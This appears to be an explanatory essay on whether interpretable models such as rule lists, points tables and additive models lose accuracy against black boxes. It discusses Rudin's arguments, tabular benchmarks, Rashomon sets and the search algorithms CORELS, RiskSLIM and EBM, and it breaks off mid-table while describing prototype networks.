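Studies sometimes find that an interpretable model predicts more accurately than a black box. This can happen because researchers can't try every model, and a flexible black box that fits its training data too closely may do worse on new cases than a simple model. The measured difference in accuracy depends on the data, on how hard the researchers searched for a good model of each kind, and on which models they counted as interpretable.

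### A chart without data

DARPA's chart of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has no data behind it and no units on its axes, and Rudin asks which algorithms could have produced it. Comparing CART, a decision-tree program from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 would partly measure 34 years of progress in computing. Removing parts of a complex model until it predicts badly also creates a trade-off, but analysts don't build simple models for real problems that way.

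These are good reasons to ignore the chart, but they don't show that the opposite is true. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still describes lenders as facing a trade-off, because tree ensembles predict better than logistic regression while regulators require specific reasons for a refusal. Rudin thinks belief in this trade-off discourages researchers from trying to build interpretable models. If she is right, there may be problems where an interpretable model would lose little accuracy, but nobody has tried one.

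### Reworking the data

Some of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The records included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and results from a new manhole inspection programme. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team improved performance much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the records and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and reprocessing the data. Its most accurate models were sparse and used features the team had constructed during this process.

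Rudin concludes that interpretability can improve accuracy in projects like this one. She therefore objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed data set, which is how almost all benchmarks work.

But cleaner records and better features would help a black box too. To measure how much accuracy an interpretable model loses, if any, the team would have to train both kinds of model on the improved data. The argument for interpretable models is that they made the faults easier to find, but post-hoc explanations can sometimes do that as well. LIME, for example, revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". The power-grid project is good evidence that work on the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm, but it's weaker evidence that this work requires an interpretable model.

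The 2018 FICO competition is a second case. An additive model won one of the categories even though the rules called for a black box, which shows that an interpretable model could compete on real credit data. However, a prize in a contest about explanation doesn't measure a difference in accuracy, and each case is a single project, whereas estimating the usual difference requires many data sets.

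### Average differences

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that the statistician David Hand had found more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets.

A simple model with nine-tenths of a black box's predictive power can still make considerably more mistakes. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and the black box raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, the simple model reaches 86%. It then makes 14 mistakes in every 100 cases, compared with 10 for the black box.

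More recent comparisons use generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature. Each curve can be plotted. The curve for age, for example, might fall steeply until 25 and then level off. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular data sets, tuning all of them in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This supports Rudin's modest claim, since accuracy doesn't have to fall whenever interpretability rises, but black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average.

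Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, accept this as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. They also warn that researchers often publish comparisons when introducing their own model, and that these comparisons can unintentionally favour it. Kruschel and colleagues were evaluating existing models, but one of the team, Mathias Kraus, had helped develop one of the GAMs that did well.

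Selbæk and Hammer had no such stake in the result, because they were testing explanation methods and included other models only as reference points. These are their average AUCs:

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The GAM's deficit is 0.017, half the linear model's. Selbæk and Hammer attribute it to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

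The 0.017 gap comes from the 8 of the 13 real data sets that have yes-or-no outcomes. It probably understates the loss in accuracy from using a GAM, because the black-box score is an average over four types of model, and someone who picked the best of the four for each data set would do better than the average. On the other hand, the GAM was a basic one, and newer GAMs can include some interactions.

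### Default settings and tuned models

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), developed at Microsoft Research, are GAMs that learn their curves from boosted trees. The program goes through the features in turn, and each small tree may use only one of them, so the result is still a sum of separate curves. The program can then add terms for selected pairs of features:

log-odds = β + Σ f(i)(x(i)) + Σ f(i,j)(x(i), x(j))

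Here β is a constant, each f(i) is the curve for one feature, and each f(i,j) is a grid of values for two features. An EBM could represent model A exactly, because A depends on only one pair of features.

The documentation for the EBM software suggests that the price is zero. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, reprint its AUCs for three data sets, with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, as one of the black boxes:

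| Data set | Logistic regression | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The heart-disease row is suspect because XGBoost did worse there than ordinary logistic regression. XGBoost had probably overfitted a small data set, and better settings might have prevented that. The interpretable model's higher accuracy in this row may only show that XGBoost was a weak baseline.

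Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a much larger benchmark, *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets, kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, and ran 16 types of model on them. They update the public ranking as new models appear.

The ranking uses Elo scores, as chess does. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 10 data sets for every one it loses, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. Erickson and colleagues scored most models with default settings, again after trying 200 other settings, and a third time after combining the predictions from several settings. LightGBM and CatBoost in this table are boosted trees, like XGBoost:

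| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |

With default settings, EBM matches LightGBM and is only slightly behind XGBoost. Tuning and combining raise LightGBM's score by 326 points but EBM's by only 90. Liyanage and Thayasivam also found that tuning does little for EBMs, changing the AUC by less than 0.002 on each of their three data sets.

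This explains much of the disagreement between studies. Researchers who run every model with its default settings may find that interpretable models involve no loss of accuracy, while those who tune every model will usually find some loss. An organisation with nobody to tune its models might lose very little accuracy by choosing an EBM, unless it would otherwise have used CatBoost, which does well without tuning.

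After tuning, the lead of 240 points means that LightGBM should beat EBM on about four data sets in five. Elo only counts wins, though, and a model could win every time by a tiny margin. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report a measure they call improvability:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error of any model) / (model's error)

Average improvability is 14.4% for EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 7.6% for CatBoost. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on some data set, its error is 0.100. An improvability of 14.4% means the best model's error is 14.4% lower, so its AUC is about 0.914, or 1.4 points higher than EBM's.

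However, nobody knows in advance which model will be best. A user who had already chosen CatBoost would, at its average improvability, get about 0.907 on the same data, only 0.7 points more than with EBM. These conversions use averages over very different data sets, so they show the typical size of the difference, not what a particular hospital should expect.

Newer black boxes have probably widened the accuracy gap since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without separate training. Erickson and colleagues already found them strongest on small data sets, which are common in medicine. In a June 2026 copy of the ranking for 36 smaller data sets in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, one of these models, TabPFN-3, is 253 points ahead of a tuned LightGBM. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still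 beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for the latest foundation models on another benchmark of 189 classification tasks.

The gap in accuracy between interpretable models and the best model of any type grows whenever black boxes improve and interpretable models do not. A 2019 study that found no gap may have been right at the time but may now be out of date.

### Which data sets?

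Averages can also hide very large differences. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared three ordinary black boxes (a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network) with logistic regression and a decision tree. It measured macro F1, which is high when a model finds most members of each class with few false alarms. Macro F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

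| Data set | Best black box | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| Income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Gesture phases | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

The difference is smallest, at 0.015, on the credit data, which come closest to a high-stakes decision about a person. These data contain only 1,000 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

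Meaningful features evidently don't guarantee that an interpretable model will lose little accuracy. Rudin could reply that the gesture data fall outside her claim, since a single measurement of a moving hand means little, but she couldn't say the same of the forest data, whose features include the elevation and slope of the land.

Rudin would have a stronger objection to the choice of interpretable models. Logistic regression and a standard decision tree are old methods, and the comparison includes no GAM or modern rule list. It therefore resembles the comparison between CART and deep learning that she considers unfair, and interpretability may reduce accuracy on these data sets by much less than the last column suggests.

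Rudin's claim is also about data that analysts have already worked on. Erickson and colleagues note that they did no feature engineering, the construction of new features from existing ones, and that doing so could change the ranking. It might help simple models more. If a loan's risk depends on debt divided by income, a tree ensemble can approximate the ratio with many small steps, but a points table can use the ratio only if someone supplies it as a feature. A benchmark with fixed data can't show how often an expert would have found such a feature. It measures how much accuracy analysts give up by using an interpretable model on the data as they are. Rudin's claim is harder to test because it assumes that analysts do more work on the data.

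### What counts as interpretable?

Elhadri and colleagues made their comparison to introduce XNNTab, a neural network that they call fully interpretable. If XNNTab counts as interpretable, its score of 0.634 on the gesture data reduces the difference in scores from 0.190 to 0.004. On the forest data, its score of 0.878 reduces the difference from 0.098 to 0.064.

XNNTab first trains an ordinary neural network. It then breaks the network's internal signals into a larger set of learned features, designed so that few are active at once, and adds up the active ones to make a prediction. Finally, a separate program searches for a short rule to describe each feature, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under, fewer than 12 years of education".

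Each rule is easy to read, but a prediction can involve many of them. For the gesture data, an average of 32 learned features are active per decision, and their rules have about 2.8 conditions each, so there are roughly 90 conditions to check. For the forest data, there are about 250. A spam decision needs only about three rules.

The rules are also inexact. One of those for the income data applies to only 24% of the people who strongly activate the learned feature that it describes. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they find the rules after training and can't always find one. By Rudin's definitions, those rules are post-hoc explanations of a neural network, so it's doubtful that XNNTab reduces the price of interpretability at all. (Some neural networks have a better claim to be interpretable by design.)

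Billa and colleagues also use a broad definition. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and included k-nearest neighbours, which finds the past cases most similar to a new one and predicts from their outcomes. The procedure is easy to understand, but the model can't be written down on a page because it consists of all the past cases.

Their study includes no black boxes, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between them and interpretable models, but it does affect how to read the other comparisons. For numerical predictions, EBMs and programs that search for a formula were consistently among the best. For yes-or-no predictions, no interpretable method was reliably better than the rest, and the characteristics of a data set didn't help predict which would be best. A study that compares one or two interpretable models with a dozen black boxes will therefore tend to overestimate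 the gap, because it may not include the best interpretable model for a particular data set. TabArena has this problem, since its main interpretable models are EBMs and linear models.

Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for the sparsest model took much longer to train. They call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax", a term that could be misread as meaning a loss of accuracy.

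Even an EBM is far from the five-line scoring system. With 48 features it would have 48 curves, and perhaps several grids for pairs. A judge could look up each contribution and see how the total arose, but she would need a computer to do it in reasonable time. If a court insisted on a model that she could work out with a pencil, the price could be higher than the figures for EBM suggest. Rudin's argument often draws its appeal from very small models, while much of the recent evidence for equal accuracy comes from larger ones. (Whether people actually understand either type better than a black box is a separate question.)

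### When do one or two points matter?

On tabular data, a good GAM often seems to score a point or two lower than a black box, though the gap is close to zero on some data sets and may be much larger on others. Whether that is a lot depends partly on how many errors there were to begin with. A drop in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the number of mistakes, but a drop from 66% to 65%, roughly the level of the models in Broward County, increases them by only 3%. In Selbæk and Hammer's averages, the black boxes rank 8.3% of pairs wrongly and the GAM ranks 10% wrongly, about a fifth more.

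The effect of a one-point difference in accuracy also depends on the number of decisions. It means 1,000 more wrong predictions a year for a state whose courts make 100,000 bail decisions, and three more for a hospital with 300 patients. An error may matter as much to a patient as to a defendant, but the hospital will struggle to establish that the difference exists. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone typically moves measured accuracy by 1.3 points in either direction. Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, though a small hospital may still have to choose without knowing which model is better.

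A model's accuracy in use can also differ from its benchmark result. TabArena includes only data sets that researchers can reasonably split at random, so its test cases resemble its training cases. A court uses a model trained on people released years ago to assess people arrested today, and any resulting loss of accuracy could easily exceed a point or two. Either type of model could be affected. Rudin adds that typing errors may make models with many inputs less accurate in practice than in tests.

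Some mistakes are also worse than others. A doctor might reasonably accept a black box she can't read if its extra point of accuracy comes from detecting a few more seizures. The benefit is much smaller if the point comes from slightly better predictions of which low-risk defendants will miss a court date. A regulator who adopted Rudin's rule would have to decide how small a difference counts as equal performance, and would struggle to justify using the same figure in both cases.

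## Why would an accurate simple model exist, and how is one found?

Benchmarks can only compare models already found, so a better simple model may exist even if the best one tested does badly. Rudin therefore needs a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist for many problems, and programs that can find them.

### Many good models

Rudin's reasoning starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), that a finite data set usually has many different models with about the same accuracy. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

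Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as follows:

Rashomon set = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, L(best) is the lowest error of any model in the class, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best tree misclassifies 34% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 35%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

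Rudin argues like this:

1. The data are finite and uncertain, so they cannot single out one model.
2. Many models that make different predictions are therefore almost as accurate as the best one.
3. A large and varied set of models probably contains some that a simpler model can approximate well.
4. The set therefore probably contains a simple model too.

The models in a Rashomon set need to be varied as well as numerous. A million neural networks that differ only in the tenth decimal place of one weight would make a large set, but nobody could interpret any of them. Random forests, neural networks and other very different models often perform similarly on the same data, which leads Rudin to suspect that large, varied sets are common. She deliberately avoids the broader claim that nature follows simple laws. Her argument is still a conjecture in the 2019 article, where she introduces it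 with "If this theory holds".

### What the theorems assume

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tried to prove the step from a large set to a simple model. One of their theorems treats the simple models as a random sample from a larger, more complex class. If a share r of the complex class is good, the probability that k randomly chosen models include at least one good one is about:

1 − (1 − r)^k

Semenova and colleagues calculate how many simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that the best one's training error is close to the lowest true error in a class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the class is good, 526 simple models are enough, and if 0.1% is good, 5,156 are enough.

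They acknowledge that the example is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. The simple models might all be in a part of the class that contains no good ones. Another of their theorems replaces the random sample with two assumptions: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model changes its loss only by a limited amount. Under these assumptions, larger Rashomon sets contain a larger number of accurate simple models.

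This theorem depends mainly on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, which is already most of what Rudin wants to establish.

The assumption's plausibility depends on the number of features. According to results that Semenova and colleagues list, a staircase with ten levels can match any risk curve between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. For smooth functions of d features, the guaranteed error of a staircase with N steps on a fixed grid shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes twice as many steps with one feature but 1,024 times as many with ten. Real risks may be much easier to approximate than this guarantee suggests, but someone would have to check, and Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are not simple to verify in practice.

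### Measuring the Rashomon set

Semenova and colleagues also estimated Rashomon ratios for 38 standard data sets. For each split of the data, they sampled 250,000 decision trees with seven levels of questions and estimated what share of all such trees came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. They then trained five kinds of model on each data set, from logistic regression and single decision trees to random forests and boosted trees.

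On the data sets with the largest ratios, the training accuracies of all five were within about five points of each other, and all five did about as well on new cases. This supports Rudin's argument, but the gap between a good additive model and a black box is usually only a point or two, so agreement within five points can't establish that simple models are equally accurate.

Even the largest ratios were only around 10^−37 percent. For the theorem about random samples to apply at that ratio, there would have to be more than 10^39 simple models, but 100 possible conditions yield fewer than a million lists of three rules. The theorem therefore gives no assurance for these data sets. The ratios may be low partly because so many trees with seven levels are useless, and the trees that people would want to use are not a random sample. The evidence that simple models do well on these data sets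 comes from training them and measuring their accuracy.

On some other data sets, all five kinds of model did well even though the estimated ratio was small, so similar accuracy is only an indirect sign of a large Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues still recommend it as a quick test. An analyst can run several standard programs, and if they all do about equally well, a slower search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

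### Noise

Rudin's examples come mostly from courts and hospitals, where outcomes are hard to predict. Whether police arrest a released prisoner again depends partly on things nobody knows at the time, such as whether he will find a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this noise is a reason to expect simple models to do well:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
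2. This makes it more likely that a model will look good on the training data and do worse on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the difference on held-out data and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler model may do well too.

As an example of the path's first step, suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and noise then reverses 20% of the outcomes at random. The model's error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance typically moves its measured error by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without the noise.

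Semenova and colleagues prove that noise increases this variation when it reverses outcomes at random, affects some groups more than others, or is concentrated among borderline cases. They simulated the analyst's reaction on four data sets by using held-out data to choose a decision tree's depth, and the best depth fell as they added noise. Their proof of the last step covers decision trees with yes-or-no features, under assumptions about how accurate the trees' final groups are and how many features are useless. They also measured the Rashomon ratio on 19 data sets and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

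In another experiment, they added noise to 12 data sets by reversing up to 25% of the outcomes, then counted the near-best small decision trees. On average, the number rose as they added more noise. Even before they reversed any outcomes, noisy data sets, such as the COMPAS records and the FICO credit data, had more near-best trees than cleaner ones, such as a collection of car ratings.

This makes Rudin's argument more plausible for the fields she cares about, but the experiment compares trees only with other trees. A data set could have thousands of equally good small trees and a black box that is more accurate than any of them. Semenova and colleagues conclude that the accuracy advantage of black boxes is a "false premise" in criminal justice, healthcare and lending, which goes further than their evidence. In their limitations section, they say more cautiously that the connection between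 noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

### Where the argument stops

Rudin's argument makes an accurate simple model likely, but it cannot guarantee one for any particular problem. It also becomes weaker as the data become cleaner. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of cases about which two near-best models disagree on average:

average disagreement ≤ 2 × (L + θ) × (1 − (L + θ)) + 2θ

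L is the lowest training error and θ is again the margin. With θ at 0.01, near-best models can disagree on up to 47.5% of cases if the best model is wrong on 34%, but on at most 5.9% if it is wrong on only 1%. In the second case, the near-best models vary so little that their variety gives little reason to expect a simple one among them.

Clean data can still have a simple model. In a few of the 38 data sets from the earlier study, a single question separated the two classes. But some exact patterns can't be captured by any sparse model. The last digit of a bank card number, for example, is a check on all the others. A model that is given only 15 of the 16 digits of a randomly generated number has no useful information about whether the number is valid.

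Large amounts of data also weaken the argument. With 1,000 cases and an error of about 34%, chance typically moves the measured error by 1.5 percentage points, so nobody can reliably tell apart two models whose true errors differ by one point. With 100,000 cases, chance typically moves it by only 0.15 points. An analyst may still set θ at one point and call every model in the Rashomon set good, but some of them are now measurably worse than the best, and choosing one of those means knowingly accepting a less accurate model.

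### A price for every rule

Even if an accurate simple model exists, somebody has to find it. For models made of rules, Rudin gives the penalised training problem this form:

minimise (share of training cases that the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model)

Size can be the number of rules in a list or the number of end points in a decision tree. The constant λ is the price of each one. With 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, a rule costs as much as ten errors:

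| Change to the model | Change in error | Change in size penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule that removes 8 errors | −0.008 | +0.010 | +0.002, refused |
| Add a rule that removes 15 errors | −0.015 | +0.010 | −0.005, kept |
| Add two rules that together remove 25 errors | −0.025 | +0.020 | −0.005, kept |

At λ = 0.005, the program would also keep the rule that removes 8 errors. No theorem determines the right λ. Rudin and colleagues suggest testing several values on held-out data or choosing one that reflects how much accuracy the users would give up for a shorter model.

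The last row of the table shows why the search is hard. Suppose that each of the two rules would remove only 8 errors alone. A program that adds one rule at a time, and keeps only those that remove enough errors to justify their addition, will reject both even though they work well together. CART and most other older tree programs are greedy in this way, because they choose the best next question without accounting for what could follow it. Rudin says that such programs might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

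When a greedy program's model predicts badly, the analyst also can't tell whether no small model is good enough or the program missed a good one. Comparing every possible model would settle this, but there are far too many. With 100 possible conditions, there are about 9 billion lists of exactly five rules.

### How CORELS avoids trying every list

CORELS, the program that produced the three rules for Broward County, gives the same answer as comparing every possible list would. It saves time by skipping groups of lists that it can prove do not contain the best one.

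It builds lists from the top down. If a rule near the top applies to a person, that rule determines the prediction, and the program can't correct a mistake about that person by adding rules further down. The mistakes of the opening rules therefore set a minimum for every list that begins with them. Angelino and colleagues write this lower bound as:

lower bound = (share of cases that the opening rules get wrong) + λ × (number of opening rules)

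Suppose there are 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and 330 errors. Its total is 0.330 + 0.030 = 0.360. CORELS then evaluates a pair of opening rules that already get 345 cases wrong. Their lower bound is 0.345 + 0.020 = 0.365, so no list that begins with them can beat 0.360. With 100 possible conditions, this one calculation lets CORELS discard more than 900,000 lists of up to five rules that begin with the pair, along with all the longer ones that do.

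If the opening rules had misclassified only 335 cases, the lower bound would be 0.355, still below 0.360. But a third rule would add at least 0.010, bringing the total to 0.365 or more. CORELS would therefore check the two-rule list itself and discard every longer list that begins with those rules.

Angelino and colleagues prove several other results that shorten the search:

- Each rule in the best list must decide at least a share λ of the cases. Here that means ten people, because a rule that decides fewer can't remove enough errors to pay for itself.
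- A list with no rules is wrong about at most half the cases, so the best list can't have more than 1/(2λ) rules. With λ = 0.01 that is 50, and the limit falls as the program finds better lists.
- If two people have identical features and different outcomes, every possible model is wrong about one of them. The program can count these unavoidable errors in advance.
- The same opening rules in a different order decide the same cases, so the program needs to keep only the best order. Angelino and colleagues say that they could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this shortcut.

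CORELS can explore the possible lists in several orders. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order may affect the speed but not the final result, as long as the program has enough time and memory.

Rudin reports that CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. On data sets with thousands of cases and hundreds of possible rules, Angelino and colleagues generally found the best list within seconds and needed about 10 minutes to prove it was the best. They describe the program as suitable for "large (not massive) problems".

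The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made from the conditions CORELS received. It doesn't show that the list will be the most accurate for new people. CORELS also needs yes-or-no features, so the analyst has to divide age into ranges before the search starts. If the risk changes sharply at 23 and the analyst supplied only a cut at 25, even the best list CORELS can find will have the cut in the wrong place.

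### Optimal trees

A rule list is a decision tree in which every question has one branch that ends immediately. In a general tree, both branches can lead to further questions, which makes the tree more flexible but a good one much harder to find. With 100 conditions to choose from, there are 970,200 lists of three rules but about 90 trillion full trees with three levels of questions.

A tree's first question divides people into two groups. The best questions for one group don't depend on those used for the other, so a program can reduce the work by solving the two problems separately. Different sequences of questions can also produce the same group. For example, asking about age and then sex produces the same group of young men as asking about sex and then age. The program can store its solution for that group and reuse it.

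These shortcuts and lower bounds like those in CORELS make the search possible for small trees. The number of possible trees still grows very quickly with each extra level, so the programs are best suited to short trees, which are also the ones people can read.

### Whole-number points

RiskSLIM, which produced the five-line scoring system, has to choose a whole number of points for every feature. If it may use anything from −10 to 10 points for each of 48 features, there are about 3 × 10^63 possible tables. It looks for the one that solves:

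minimise (average logistic loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points)

The logistic loss for one person is log(1 + e^(−s)) if the outcome occurred and log(1 + e^(s)) if it did not, where s is the person's score. It is small when the model gives a high risk to someone who was later arrested and large when the predicted risk is far from what happened. Ustun and Rudin use it instead of counting errors because they want the predicted risks to match how often the outcome occurs.

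Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression to whole numbers is a shortcut that can discard useful information. If three warning signs have weights of 0.4 each, all three round to zero, so a patient with all three gets no points for them, even though the weights add up to 1.2. A table that gave one point to one of the signs might do better, but rounding each weight separately would never produce it.

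RiskSLIM uses a method called cutting planes. The loss has the shape of a bowl, and a flat sheet that touches the bowl at one point lies below it, or touches it, everywhere else. Several such sheets together form a rough copy of the bowl from below. The copy is useful because calculating the real loss means going through every person's record, while calculating the height of a few sheets does not. A standard cutting-plane program repeats these steps:

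1. Find the table with the lowest total on the rough copy.
2. Calculate the real loss of that table.
3. Add a new sheet that touches the bowl there, which makes the copy more accurate.
4. Stop when the lowest total on the copy equals the lowest real total so far, because no table can then be better.

This works well if the weights can be any numbers. If they must be whole numbers, the first step takes exponentially longer with each repetition, and the program stalls. Ustun and Rudin avoid this by refining the copy during a single search. The search begins by allowing fractions. If the solution gives 0.6 points for youth, the program splits the problem into one branch with at most 0 points for youth and another with at least 1. It adds a new sheet only when it reaches a solution in which every weight is a whole number, and it drops any branch that can no longer contain the best table.

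Ustun and Rudin report that RiskSLIM consistently produced scores that performed as well as any they tested, and that training took minutes. Training time grows in proportion to the number of records, so large samples are manageable. The number of features is more limiting, and Rudin calls the method practical for "a moderate number of variables". She also mentions a collaborator who had spent months making a medical score by adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped him.

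The proof of optimality is useful even when the result is disappointing. If doctors allow only four inputs and the best possible table isn't accurate enough, they know their limit is the problem. They can then allow a fifth input and see how much training performance improves.

### One curve at a time

An explainable boosting machine doesn't look for the smallest model, so it can avoid this kind of search. It builds its curves in many small steps:

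1. It divides each feature into ranges and starts with the same prediction for everyone.
2. It fits a very small tree to the remaining errors and allows the tree to use only one feature, such as age.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the curve for age.
4. It does the same for the next feature, and starts again with the first once it has been through them all.
5. After many rounds, it adds up all the trees for each feature, which gives one value for each range of that feature. These values are the curve.

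Suppose the model currently underestimates the risk for people under 25. The next tree for age might add 0.50 to their log-odds and subtract 0.10 from everyone else's. If the program uses one hundredth of each tree, the age curve rises by 0.005 below 25 and falls by 0.001 from 25 up. The steps are small so that the order in which the program handles the features makes little difference. Young people have usually had less time to collect arrests, so age and prior arrests are related. With large steps, the program could assign an effect to whichever feature came first, even if it belonged partly to the other.

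The program adds the grids for pairs of features afterwards, choosing the pairs that it estimates would reduce the remaining errors most.

Fitting an EBM does not prove that its curves are the best possible. The model also normally keeps a curve for every feature it receives, so a hospital that wants a score with four inputs still has to decide which four to use.

### The cost of searching

Searching for the sparsest model takes substantial computing time, the "interpretability tax" that Billa and colleagues measured. Even an hour of training hardly matters for a finished model, because a court might use the model for years without running the program again. The time matters more during development. An analyst who tests five values of λ and divides the data into ten parts has to run the program 50 times. At 10 minutes a run, that takes more than eight hours on one computer, and she has to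 repeat it whenever she finds a mistake in the data. Rudin's case for interpretable models relies on this kind of repeated correction. One remedy is to use a fast program while cleaning the data and leave the full search until the end.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The Rashomon effect makes it easier to believe that a good simple model exists, but makes any one model harder to defend. Suppose two rule lists are each wrong about 340 of 1,000 defendants, and 300 of these errors are the same. The lists are equally accurate, yet they make different predictions about 80 people. The reasons for their predictions may also differ, because one list might rely on age and the other on the number of past charges.

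Removing a few records from the training data and running a tree program again may produce a completely different tree that is just as accurate. Critics of decision trees often mention this instability. Rudin replies that it also affects linear models with correlated features, and she suspects that large Rashomon sets cause it.

She regards instability as an advantage because it gives experts a choice. If arrests and convictions predict equally well, a court can choose the model that uses convictions, because an arrest may reflect how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. A doctor can choose the score whose inputs are already in the patient's chart. Penalties that make a program more stable would also make it harder for experts to get the model they prefer.

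Rudin acknowledges that other researchers consider instability a defect, citing *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, a 2019 survey by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues. Their view is most convincing when people interpret a model to learn about the world. If a biologist's model ranks one protein as most important, but ranks a different one first after she removes five patients from the data, she has no good reason to believe either result.

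Rudin limits her claim to models used only for prediction, not for finding causes, so she could agree that the biologist should not take either protein to be a cause. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the model is meant to predict or to identify causes.

The problem remains even when the model is used only for prediction. A defendant among the 80 has a faithful account of exactly how the court's list classified him, but he can object that an equally accurate list would have classified him differently. Räz's refused borrower makes the same complaint when she asks why the lender didn't use a model that would have approved her. A lender could also misuse the freedom to choose by picking whichever accurate model refuses the customers it doesn't want.

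Black boxes have this problem too. Retraining a neural network from a different starting point may also change its predictions for some people, but it is harder to see why. Averaging many models, as a random forest does, makes the predictions more stable, but the result is no longer a model that people can read.

One remedy is to find all the near-best models instead of one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to do this for rule lists, and TreeFARMS does it for small decision trees. The search takes more work because the program must also search families of lists that can't contain the best list but might contain a near-best one. In the example where the best total was 0.360, a margin of 0.010 would mean keeping every family with a lower bound of up to 0.370, including the one at 0.365 that CORELS discarded.

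A court could then check how many of the near-best lists predict that a particular defendant will be arrested. If nearly all do, the choice of list made little difference to him, but if only half do, the judge has good reason to give the prediction very little weight.

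## Can a neural network be interpretable by design?

Rule lists, points tables and additive curves need features that are meaningful on their own. Individual pixels aren't, so an interpretable model for photographs has to take another form. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage for images, but she thinks a network can be interpretable if its designers constrain how it arrives at a prediction.

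Rudin bases the constraint on how people explain visual judgements. A birdwatcher may say that a bird is a sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of other sparrows. Rudin wants a network to calculate its answer by making such comparisons, so that the explanation is part of the calculation. Her example is the prototype network, which she helped to develop. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained one called ProtoPNet to recognise 200 bird species.

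### From image patch to prediction

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary image network and replaces its final layer. For each photograph, it works like this:

1. The image network divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches and turns each patch into a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. The model compares these lists with its prototypes, ten for every species. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular blue jay.
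3. For each prototype, the model picks the closest patch and converts the distance between the two lists into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The formula for the score is:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the two lists, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. The score is high when the distance is small and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

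These are invented numbers for one photograph, with only two species, two prototypes for each and ε = 0.0001:

| Prototype | d² to the closest patch | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
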